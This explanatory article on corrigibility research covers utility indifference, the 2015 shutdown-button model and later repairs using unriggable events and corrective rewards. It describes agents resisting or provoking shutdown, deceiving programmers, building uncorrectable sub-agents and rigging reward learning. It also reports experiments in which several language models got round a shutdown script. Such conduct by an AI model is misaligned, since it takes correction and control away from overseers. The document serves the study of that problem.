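# Utility indifference and the corrigibility proofs of 2017 to 2021

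## What did the 2015 corrigibility paper leave unsolved?

Utility indifference is a way to design an artificial agent so that, by its own measure of success, it neither gains nor loses when its operators shut it down or change its goals. It is part of research on corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down and, ideally, assists them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed indifference in 2010. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) put one version of it into a small mathematical model and showed that it goes wrong in two ways. Armstrong wrote the paper with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced it on 18 October 2014, before a workshop in Austin the following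 January. The abstract described the problem as "wide-open". Between 2017 and 2021 Armstrong, his co-author Xavier O'Rourke and the independent researcher Koen Holtman published repairs, and Holtman claimed to have closed the major open points.

### Why an agent would resist shutdown

The agent in this literature is an expected utility maximiser. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In a talk transcribed as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Stephen Omohundro gives the example of a chess machine that should also play checkers. The machine needs a way to weigh one game against the other, and the utility function supplies the weights. For each available action, the agent multiplies every outcome's utility by its probability given that action, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. A theorem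 that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it were doing this calculation.

Suppose an agent's utility function counts paperclips. The agent will make more of them if it keeps running than if someone switches it off, so any action that lowers the chance of a switch-off raises the expected total. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that this doesn't require a survival instinct. Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's code doesn't help much, because if the agent can edit that code, deleting the routine also raises the expected number of paperclips. The utility function itself has to change so that the agent has a reason to keep the routine.

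The argument needs more premises than this to forecast what real machines will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, which could include respect for what people want. A forecast therefore requires an account of which goals the agent has and how it weighs them. Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained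 how to comply. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes because it comes from one harmless task. The 2015 results concern agents that do maximise expected utility and what can be written into their utility functions, so they don't depend on how common resistance turns out to be.

Soares and colleagues rejected two shortcuts. The first was to leave the agent uncertain about its goal so that it would keep listening. But an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction, and is unsure only about what produces it, would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and would still resist programmers who tried to stop it drugging people. The second was to add penalties for deception and for blocking the button. An agent that could gain from deceiving its programmers would then look for ways to influence them that the definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues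 compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counter the heating coil, and wanted instead an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers.

### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010) proposed indifference in *Utility indifference*, using the example of a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person before defecting. But if the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, this extra step would gain it nothing and add a risk of failure. Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives an example in which the AI has a 1% chance of failure if it defects and ignores the observer, and 2% if it first takes control of the observer. The indifferent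 AI therefore ignores the observer, who can then press the detonator.

Armstrong's method makes an AI indifferent to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, without requiring anyone to understand the AI's utility function u. X is wired to a detonator and almost always comes out 1, which fires the explosives. Armstrong grouped together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, worlds with X = 0 keep their utility, and worlds with X = 1 get a constant added that makes their average equal to that of the X = 0 worlds. He grouped worlds by history because Nick Bostrom had noticed that a single correction for all worlds fails once the agent learns something. For example, take four equally likely worlds, two with X = 0 and utilities 2 and 0, and two with X = 1 and utilities 0 and 0. A single correction adds 1 to each X = 1 world, so both averages are 1.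 If the agent then rules out one world on each side, it may be left comparing 2 with 1, and it is no longer indifferent to X. Armstrong preferred a quantum event because its probability stays the same whatever the agent learns.

### The 2015 model

Soares and colleagues replaced the explosives with a shutdown button and cut the story down to three steps:

- The agent takes an action, a1.
- The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation o that includes which of the two they did.
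- The agent takes a final action, a2.

The agent knows the probability of each observation given a1. It picks a2 to maximise U(a1, o, a2) once it has seen o, and it picks a1 to maximise the expected value of U, given how it will choose later. The programmers supply two functions. The normal goal, U_N, is their first and possibly flawed attempt at writing down what they want. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards shutting down properly. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function U that meets five requirements, the desiderata:

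1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It builds sub-agents and successor agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The five desiderata are narrower than the paper's general notion of corrigibility, which also rules out deceiving the programmers and calls for the agent to repair or report broken safety measures. The authors wanted the smallest problem that shows the difficulty, and did not expect anyone to add a shutdown button like this to a real system. Later papers still use the desiderata as a standard. Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that its construction meets desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 directly, and leaves desideratum 4, on newly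 built agents, to an extension.

The obvious first attempt is to use U_N when the button stays up and to assign a fixed utility c to shutting down after a press. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can also mislead them, which lowers that probability to 0.1 but reduces the value of normal work by 1. With c = 0, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, so the agent deceives them. Now suppose c = 30 and the agent has another trick that raises the probability of a press to 0.9, again reducing the value of normal work by 1. Not using the trick is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 and using it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. If it cannot reach the button, it may deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

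Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper generalise the two halves of this example. For any action that loses the agent some utility but makes a press less likely, there is a value of c below which the agent takes it. For any such action that makes a press more likely, there is a value of c above which the agent takes it. In the example these values are 7.75 and 10.25, and the agent takes neither action when c is between them. This range shrinks as the actions lose the agent less utility. When they lose it none, the only safe value of c is 10, which is what the agent would have earned had it kept working.

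Setting c to 10 would not keep the agent indifferent, because the right value changes as the agent operates. The programmers may not even know that value when they build the agent. If an agent starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, it can do far more for U_N, so it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. An agent that suffers a setback has a reason to get itself shut down.

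### The correction term

The version of indifference in the 2015 paper makes the payoff follow the agent's prospects. If the button stays up, U equals U_N. If the programmers press it, U equals U_S plus a correction term that depends on the agent's first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]

Here E[… | …; a1] is the average over the cases that satisfy the condition after the bar, given that the agent did a1. The first half of f is a bonus that gives the agent, at the moment of the press, what it could have expected from normal work, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second half is a penalty that subtracts what the agent expects to get under the shutdown goal, which removes its reason to cause a press.

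By the time the agent chooses a2, f is a fixed number that it adds to every option alike. An agent that has seen a press therefore acts exactly as a pure U_S maximiser would (Theorem 3), and desideratum 1 holds. For the first action, add up the pressed case. The expected value of U there is E[U_S | pressed; a1] plus f(a1), the two U_S terms cancel, and E[U_N | not pressed; a1] remains. That is also the value of the unpressed case. Whatever the probability of a press, then,

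E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not pressed; a1].

In the example with the misleading agent, honesty now scores 10 and either trick scores 9. The agent will not give up any normal utility just to change the probability that the button is pressed (Theorem 4). It chooses its first action as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5), which satisfies desideratum 5 on one reading of "otherwise".

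This looks like a solution, and both of the failures come straight out of the same equation.

### Managing the news

The agent maximises an average over the cases in which the button stays up. It can raise that average by doing better work or by changing which cases the average includes.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin. Under U_N the agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it will learn the result in the same observation that tells it about the button. It has two possible first actions. It can just watch, in which case the coin and the button have nothing to do with each other:

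0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Or it can build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place the button stays up only on heads, so among the unpressed cases the probability of heads is 1:

1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm, though the coin is still fair and the agent need not have any false belief about it. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the bonus half of f adds the average score of the unpressed cases, which now include only heads. The agent therefore scores 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The problem is that f rewards an arrangement that improves nothing the programmers care about. *Corrigibility* calls this "managing the news" because the agent behaves as if tying bad outcomes to a button press made them less likely.

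An arm that presses the button on tails is fairly harmless. But the same agent would stake everything on a gamble, however unlikely it was to succeed, after arranging for the button to be pressed if the gamble failed. Without access to the button, it could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that the alarmed programmers would press it. All of this violates desideratum 3. The agent also has an incentive to prevent presses that would follow good outcomes, which violates desideratum 2. It gains by taking down an existing arm that presses the button on heads, and by changing the programmers if they tend to press the button when the agent gets what it regards as very good news.

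Years earlier, a commenter under *AI indifference through utility manipulation* had put much the same case to Armstrong. Someone indifferent to dying buys a lottery ticket with a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of winning 99, and commits to dying if it loses. If they survive, the ticket has won. Armstrong answered that his scheme compares only worlds with the same history up to the quantum event X. The ticket has already lost by then, whether X = 1 or X = 0, so a gambler who dies gets the same utility as one who loses and survives. The commenter agreed. This answer is sound for the 2010 design, but the 2015 formula has no X. It conditions on the button press itself, which the agent can influence.

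The weakness also affects an alternative described on Arbital, in which the agent gives fixed weights to the two goals, say 0.75 to the normal goal in unpressed worlds and 0.25 to the shutdown goal in pressed ones, whatever the real chance of a press. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. Unpressed worlds are then free of asteroid strikes and still carry three quarters of the weight, although their true probability is 1%. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* later argued more generally that no agent can robustly and coherently combine a weak form of indifference to an event with sane betting between actions that leave the event equally likely.

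### Machines that ignore the button

The second failure concerns what the agent builds. An agent running a construction project might write the software for the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely when the programmers press the button would take a little time and computing power, which the agent will not spend.

Theorem 6 shows that the agent will prefer one first action to another if it is better for the normal goal by any amount ε, however small, even if it makes the shutdown goal worse off after a press by an amount δ, however large. For example, suppose that skipping the halt code gives 10 on the normal goal and −1,000 on the shutdown goal, because the machinery will run on, while writing the code gives 9.99 and 0. After a press, the agent that skipped the code scores −1,000 + (10 + 1,000) = 10, and the agent that wrote it scores 0 + (9.99 − 0) = 9.99. The penalty half of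 f subtracts the expected shutdown score, which cancels the loss of 1,000. Arbital derives the rule of thumb "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function" from this argument, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post that retells the 2015 results as casino games, shows why an agent with utility indifference would not prepare for shutdown if doing so hindered its normal goal. In one game, an attendant asks you to divide $100 between a red box and a blue box, and will toss a coin to decide which one you get. He promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red, so you put everything in red and get $100 either way. Red stands for the normal goal and blue for the shutdown goal. The post also describes an AI that coordinates a fleet of drones. It would let them fall out of the sky when the shutdown button was pressed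 if preparing a safe landing beforehand interfered at all with its normal goal.

The agent also will not give up any utility to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its own code or adds hardware, which makes satisfying desideratum 1 less reassuring. Theorem 3 guarantees that the agent picks the best shutdown among the final actions still open to it, but not that its first action has left a decent one open. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt reach a similar conclusion in *Human Control* (2023). They prove that indifference yields a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions under several conditions, including that the agent can still obey at its second decision whatever it did at its first. They write that an indifferent agent does not prepare for the instruction and may therefore build sub-agents that nobody can correct.

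### What the authors made of it

Soares and colleagues thought managing the news was the easier of the two failures to fix. It reminded them of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised that theory for recommending this sort of behaviour. They thought counterfactual reasoning might help, by making the bonus depend on what would have happened in the same case had nobody pressed the button. After tails, that outcome is worth 0 with or without the arm, so building the arm would score 5, the same as watching. They left the details to future work.

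*Corrigibility* presents the neglect of shutdown as a harder problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the balancing technique. It notes that a variant in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) avoids this neglect but still leads an agent to accept bad gambles. It suggests that no simple combination of U_N and U_S will work, and that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation altogether. Fallenstein later discussed in a forum post how far the negative result generalises. A different formula doesn't help if it leads to the same choices, because those choices cause the bad consequences. A solution has to change the first action, and with it the meaning of "otherwise maximise U_N".

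Even with that settled, someone would have to write U_S and decide, for example, what an agent should do about a half-finished building when someone presses the shutdown button. Stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site would keep parts of the agent running for days.

The 2015 paper identifies a conflict between two of its own requirements, which underlies the machinery example. Desideratum 5, read strictly, requires the agent to behave before a press exactly as a U_N maximiser would, and a U_N maximiser devotes no resources to a shutdown that U_N does not reward. Desideratum 4 requires the agent to build only machines that obey the button, which usually takes resources. The paper does not specify how much the agent should be willing to use for this. Leaving the amount unlimited would not work either, because the agent could use up valuable resources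 repeatedly verifying that it was still able to shut down.

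## How can a reward depend on an event the agent has no reason to influence?

The 2015 agent managed the news because its score depended on a button press that it could bring about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, looked for ways to make a reward depend on events without giving the agent that opening. They separated three goals that earlier work on indifference had mixed together. One is to have an agent follow different rewards depending on what happens, and another is to have it act as if a certain event would never happen. (The remaining goal, a seamless transition from one reward to another, needs correction terms.)

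Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent that alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. Its history is the record of its actions and observations so far, and its world model gives the probability of each possible next observation. They assume that this model is correct.

### The concert robot

A robot works at a concert venue where only mature guests should get drinks. For each guest, it first decides whether to give out a wristband and later whether to serve a drink. Half the guests are mature. The robot can judge by a guest's looks, which gives the right answer two times out of three, or it can ask for ID. After the wristband decision, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a human checks the guest's ID. If the robot made a mistake, the human gives the guest a wristband or takes theirs away, and the robot gets a penalty.

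The robot has two rewards:

- The assessment reward is −1 if the robot asks for ID and −1 if it gets a penalty.
- The drink reward is +1 for serving a guest who has a wristband, −1 for serving a guest who doesn't, and 0 if the robot serves no drink.

The assessment reward works well by itself. Suppose a guest looks mature. Giving out a wristband is a mistake with probability 1/3, and a human notices with probability 1/100, so the expected loss is 1/300. Withholding the wristband has an expected loss of 2/300, and asking for ID loses a full point. The robot therefore judges guests by their looks and never asks for ID.

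Adding the drink reward ruins this. If the robot still goes by looks, half of the guests end up with a wristband and get a drink, which is worth 1/2, and penalties cost 1/300 on average:

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300

If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches an immature guest with probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. The robot then loses a point and serves no drink. In all other cases it serves a drink and gains a point:

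199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100

The robot gives everyone a wristband. About half of the people it serves are now immature, compared with about a third when it judged guests by their looks. Its beliefs are correct, and it still serves only guests with wristbands, as the drink reward requires. But the wristband was meant to indicate something about the guest, and the robot has made it uninformative.

### Riggable and unriggable events

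Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event X unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to its expected probability. For every history h and any two policies π and π′ that the agent might follow from there,

P(X | h, π) = P(X | h, π′).

An event that fails this test is riggable. Having a wristband is riggable, because its probability is 1/2 if the robot judges by appearance and 199/200 if it gives everyone a wristband.

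The definition allows the agent to learn about X. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a later forum post, explains this with a tossed coin that decides which of two rewards an agent should follow. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of one reward, but beforehand it is equally likely to end up with either. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50–50, so the average is the same either way. If the agent instead turns the coin to heads, it changes the average, and the coin is no longer evidence of which reward it should follow.

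A small extra ability can make an event riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for letting in users who know a password. If the bot can send only a fixed request for the password, it finds out which users know it. If it can send any message, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and then let them in.

If X is unriggable, the designer can use what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a compound reward. The agent follows R1 if X happens and R0 if it doesn't, and weights the two by their probability until it knows:

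R = P(X | h) × R1 + (1 − P(X | h)) × R0

Suppose the robot should serve hot drinks if it rains and cold drinks otherwise. If the chance of rain is 70%, the reward for hot drinks has a weight of 0.7. The robot can read weather forecasts and prepare accordingly, but it cannot make it rain. With a riggable X, the formula doesn't define a proper reward, because the probability of X depends on what the agent does later.

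The events that matter for corrigibility, such as an operator pressing a button, are nearly always riggable. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore replace the event X with a related event that is unriggable.

### What would have happened under another policy

The policy counterfactual replaces "does the guest have a wristband?" with "would the guest have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID?" Always checking ID is the default policy, which the robot reasons about but doesn't follow. Under that policy, exactly the mature guests would have wristbands, so the new event Y is that the guest is mature.

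In general, the agent works out Y in two steps. For every state s in which the world could have started, it calculates how likely X would have been under the default policy. It then averages these numbers, weighting each by how likely that starting state is given its actual history:

P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | start in s, default policy)

Theorem 7 states that Y is always unriggable. The agent's policy doesn't affect the world's starting state or what the default policy would have led to from a given starting state. The agent can only learn more about the starting state.

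With this change, serving a guest is worth the probability that they are mature minus the probability that they aren't. For a guest who looks mature, this is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Giving everyone a wristband no longer earns anything and brings extra penalties. Asking for ID would reveal whether such a guest is mature, but its expected total is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Proposition 9 shows that the robot gives wristbands and drinks to exactly the guests it believes are mature. It still serves some immature guests, because indifference removes its reason to manipulate the wristbands but doesn't help it judge who is mature.

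The designer has to supply a sensible default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention an agent that does nothing, and one that only tries to find out about X. The designer must also choose a world model, and the agent's experience cannot show which one is right. In one model of the venue, chance decides after the robot has acted whether a human will check, while in another, chance decides this before the robot acts. Each possible history has the same probability in both models, but the models can differ on what would have happened under a different policy.

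The policy counterfactual has a worse defect when it is used for a shutdown button. If the default is to do nothing, the agent would shut down only if its operators would have pressed the button on an idle machine, which they would rarely have reason to do. The agent would treat a real press, prompted by something it did, only as evidence about whether they would have pressed the button in that hypothetical case. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is no use if people are to have actual control over the agent.

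### Reward only when someone checks

The causal counterfactual leaves the wristband with its real authority. The designer looks for two rare events that the robot cannot influence, each of which guarantees one of the wristband outcomes. In the concert example, these are "a human checks, and the guest is mature" (Y0) and "a human checks, and the guest is immature" (Y1). After a check, the wristband is always right. The robot earns +1 for serving a drink if Y0 happens, −1 if Y1 happens, and nothing if no human checks.

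When the robot sees a wristband and no penalty, it doesn't know whether anyone checked the guest. But it knows that a human who had checked an immature guest would have taken the wristband away, so Y0 is possible but Y1 is not. For a guest who looked mature, the probability of Y0 is 2/299, so the expected reward is 2/299 for serving and 0 for not serving. This small difference is enough to make the robot serve everyone with a wristband. By the same reasoning, it refuses everyone without one.

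Giving out more wristbands no longer raises the robot's expected drink reward. The robot earns this reward only from a mature guest whose ID a human checks, and the check puts a wristband on that guest whatever the robot did. Such a check happens with probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200, so the expected drink reward is 1/200 whether the robot gives everyone a wristband or decides by looks. The expected penalty is 1/200 under the first plan and 1/300 under the second, so the robot decides by looks (Proposition 12).

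Theorem 11 gives the general result. Once X is certain whatever the agent does next, the agent maximises the reward meant for X, and once X is ruled out, it maximises the other one. The theorem requires several things of Y0 and Y1:

- Both are unriggable.
- Y1 can happen only if X does, and Y0 only if X doesn't.
- They are independent of the rewards attached to them.
- The agent can never rule out both of them.

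The last condition is easy to overlook. If the robot could see that the person who checks IDs had gone home, no drink it served could change its reward, and it would have no reason to serve one guest rather than another. The first condition would fail if the staff checked more often when the robot seemed careless. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid both problems in their model by assuming that the checks occur at random and out of the robot's sight, but in a real building a designer would have to arrange this.

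A version of the paper by Armstrong alone applies the method to a button. There is a tiny probability that a quantum event, which nobody observes, either presses the button or blocks it. People nearly always decide whether the button is pressed, but the agent's reward counts only when the quantum event acts. The agent therefore gains nothing by influencing people. It still obeys the button, because if the button is pressed, the event may have pressed it and cannot have blocked it. This is close to Armstrong's detonator of 2010. Armstrong notes a flaw in the design. If the two quantum events are equally likely and the agent sees that an operator is about to press the button, it will still devote half of its preparations to the case in which the button gets stuck.

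### Acting as if an event were impossible

Suppose someone will bet any amount, at any odds, that a coin has landed tails. They may be convinced that heads is impossible, or they may know that heads is as likely as tails but not care what they win or lose if it comes up. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that the two gamblers behave identically. Both also act as if they expect a reliable witness to report tails. It's hard to define what it would mean to install a false belief in a capable agent, and much easier to change its reward.

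Effective disbelief does this by paying the agent a constant c if an event Z happens and its usual reward R if not:

R′ = P(Z | h) × c + (1 − P(Z | h)) × R

By Theorem 13, if Z is unriggable, an agent with this reward behaves exactly like an agent that maximises R and treats Z as impossible. The first term adds the same amount, c times the probability of Z, whatever the agent does, so it does not affect how policies compare. If the agent could influence Z, the size of c would affect its choices, as the size of the fixed shutdown reward did in the 2015 paper.

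In the concert example, let Z be the event that no human checks, and let c be 0. The designer can then keep the two original rewards, including the drink reward that depends on the wristband, and the robot acts as if a human will check every guest. Giving everyone a wristband is now worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 to the robot, because every immature guest brings a penalty. Going by looks is worth 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and asking for ID is worth 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. The robot again gives wristbands and drinks only to the guests it believes are mature (Proposition 14). The designer only needs to find one event Z that the robot can neither influence nor detect, instead of separate events for mature and immature guests.

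The drawback is that the robot ignores the 99 out of 100 cases in which no human checks. Suppose a stranger offers it a bet that wins 1 point if a human checks the next guest and loses 50 points if not. The true expected value is 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 50 = −49.49 points, but the robot ignores the case in which it loses, so it values the bet at +0.01 points and accepts. It would also accept if it stood to lose 5,000 points or the venue's takings. Unlike the 2015 agent with its button, the concert robot cannot control whether a human checks, but it will move bad outcomes into the cases where nobody does. The impossibility proof about indifference and sane betting suggests that a designer cannot avoid this sort of problem entirely.

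The causal counterfactual has the same weakness, but only for what the designer makes conditional on the rare events. In the concert example, only the drink reward is conditional, so the robot would refuse the bet if its stakes counted as ordinary reward. This is a practical reason to prefer the causal counterfactual when the agent handles anything valuable, even though suitable events are harder to find.

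### Learning which reward to follow

An agent that has to find out what people want constantly faces the same incentive as the concert robot. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. The paper defines a learning process as any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities for different reward functions. This definition is broad enough to include an agent that writes down its own reward and then reads it.

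Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of whichever parent it asks. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor gives 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, since the child can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child's average reward is the same whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career.

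Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal facts about the environment. The process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, for example. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one only on average, and only if the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process can require strange reward functions. In the example with two independent parents, one such function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

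A chess example shows why unriggability isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the two rewards, so that it gets a point if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and plays to lose. This problem doesn't arise for the concert robot because the causal counterfactual also requires the events to be independent of the rewards.

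A riggable process can even lead the agent to choose a policy that scores lower on every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career follows, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet it could have scored higher on both the banker's and the doctor's reward functions by avoiding that loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can be given this problem by reassigning the reward functions attached to its possible results. The best policy is then certain to score lower on every one of those functions than some other policy.

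They also ran the example on a small grid, with money on one side of the agent and a stethoscope on the other. The money is worth 10 points for a banker, and the stethoscope is worth 1 point for a doctor. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points, and the father stands closer than the mother. An agent that hasn't asked anyone weights the two careers equally. The standard agent uses the answer of the first parent it asks, while a counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would have given if it had walked straight to her.

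| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor"; the agent knows this | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor"; the agent knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, really gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father: expects 5.2, really gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
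| The same answer, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

These scores count the mother's answer as correct, so the counterfactual agent was bound to score higher when the parents could disagree. The standard agent's behavior is the more useful result. It walked across the grid to hear an answer it already knew, but did not ask when it knew the answer would be unwelcome.

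The fix is again the policy counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that has to maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the note itself. If it instead has to maximise the reward someone would have written had nobody turned it on, writing its own note doesn't help.

Koen Holtman, in a comment under *Learning and manipulating learning*, judged this line of mathematics "most likely a dead end". In his example, the process always settles on a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. The process passes the test because the agent cannot influence which reward function it gets, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The objection is correct, but it concerns a reward function that is bad from the start, which neither property was supposed to rule out. Holtman proposed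 models that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) later used a definition based on how a person's reward function changes over time. The function is uninfluenceable if, under every policy, it develops as it would have if the AI system had done nothing.

More importantly for corrigibility, Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designers have to settle in advance how every later observation will affect the agent's reward, and even define exactly what "asking" and "parent" mean. But operators need a shutdown button, or a way to change the agent's goal, mainly for the cases the designers failed to settle in advance.

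## How can an agent change goals without resisting the change?

If designers cannot decide in advance how every later observation should affect an agent's reward, they can have it pursue one reward until people decide to give it another. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a seamless transition. Before the change, the agent should behave as if it would keep its first reward forever. Afterwards, it should pursue only the second. It should never try to hasten or prevent the change. This method is the closest in their 2017 paper to the shutdown problem, where the first reward is the normal goal and the second is the shutdown goal.

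### Cake or death

The idea goes back to Armstrong's 2015 paper on motivated value selection, his term for an agent manipulating the process that gives it its values. His example is an agent that isn't sure whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It gives each a 50% chance of being right, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can settle the question by asking. Suppose it has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it fully, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and value each at one half, for a utility of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

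Armstrong found a condition that rules this out, related to unriggability but stricter. It requires that, given any fact, no action changes the expected probability that a value is the correct one. But he didn't know how to build an agent that meets it, so he turned to a "more rough and ready" design.

In this design, the agent pursues a utility function u until a signal tells it to pursue another, v. The signal passes through a device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the agent receives the signal, its utility function becomes

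v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal fails)

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The last term pays the agent what it would have expected from keeping u, and the middle term takes away what it expects from v. They correspond to the bonus and the penalty in the 2015 corrigibility paper. The agent works out both when the change happens, so the designers don't have to know the right amount when they build it. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calls this a major insight and builds on it.

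Armstrong proved that the agent acts purely on its old utility function u before the change and purely on its new one, v, after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Before the change, the agent therefore plans as if it will keep u, even when it knows that it won't. Suppose it looks after an orchard, and u counts the value of the apples it picks. They are worth 5 today and will be worth 8 next week, but the agent knows that it will stop caring about apples tomorrow. It still waits for the higher value, and so never picks them. It would also destroy everything it is going to value tomorrow to get a slightly better apple today. Armstrong accepts that this behavior may be undesirable, but says that indifference requires it.

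Soares and colleagues conceded that this variant avoids the neglect of shutdown, but objected that the agent acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and so takes bad gambles. This happens because the last term of the formula counts only the case in which the signal fails. Suppose the device blocks one signal in a million, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 point of u if the device blocks the next signal and loses 50 if it doesn't. The agent wins the point if the signal fails. If the signal gets through, the compensation includes the same point and the 50 lost points no longer matter, so the agent accepts a bet that it is almost certain to lose.

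The objection is sound, but the concession is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's own paper. He says in a footnote that his agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and could build sub-agents without it. His formula supports this, because the middle term cancels any expected loss under v, as the penalty did in the corrigibility paper.

### The corrective reward

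In a brief note, *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, Armstrong (2017) observed that one kind of compensatory reward covers all these cases. An agent has no reason to resist or cause a change from one reward and policy to another if it receives a compensatory reward equal to what it expects from the old pair minus what it expects from the new pair. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had already studied agents that people interrupt repeatedly while they learn. They proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, still learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again, and that another, Sarsa, does so after a simple modification.

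For a change of reward from R to R′ after step t, the obvious approach is to pay the agent R up to step t and R′ from then on. But the agent would then treat t as a deadline. It would have no interest in any R that it could earn only later, and it would start preparing for R′ early, even at some cost to R. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore add a single payment just after the change, which they call a corrective reward:

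C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

Here h is the agent's history up to that moment and π is its policy. The first term is the total R the agent could expect from then on if it continued to pursue R as well as possible. The second is the total R′ it actually expects to receive. Both must come from the agent's own model of the world, because indifference depends on what the agent expects. If the designers calculated that continuing was worth 10 but the agent expected 12, a compensating reward based on the designers' figure would leave the agent with a reason to resist.

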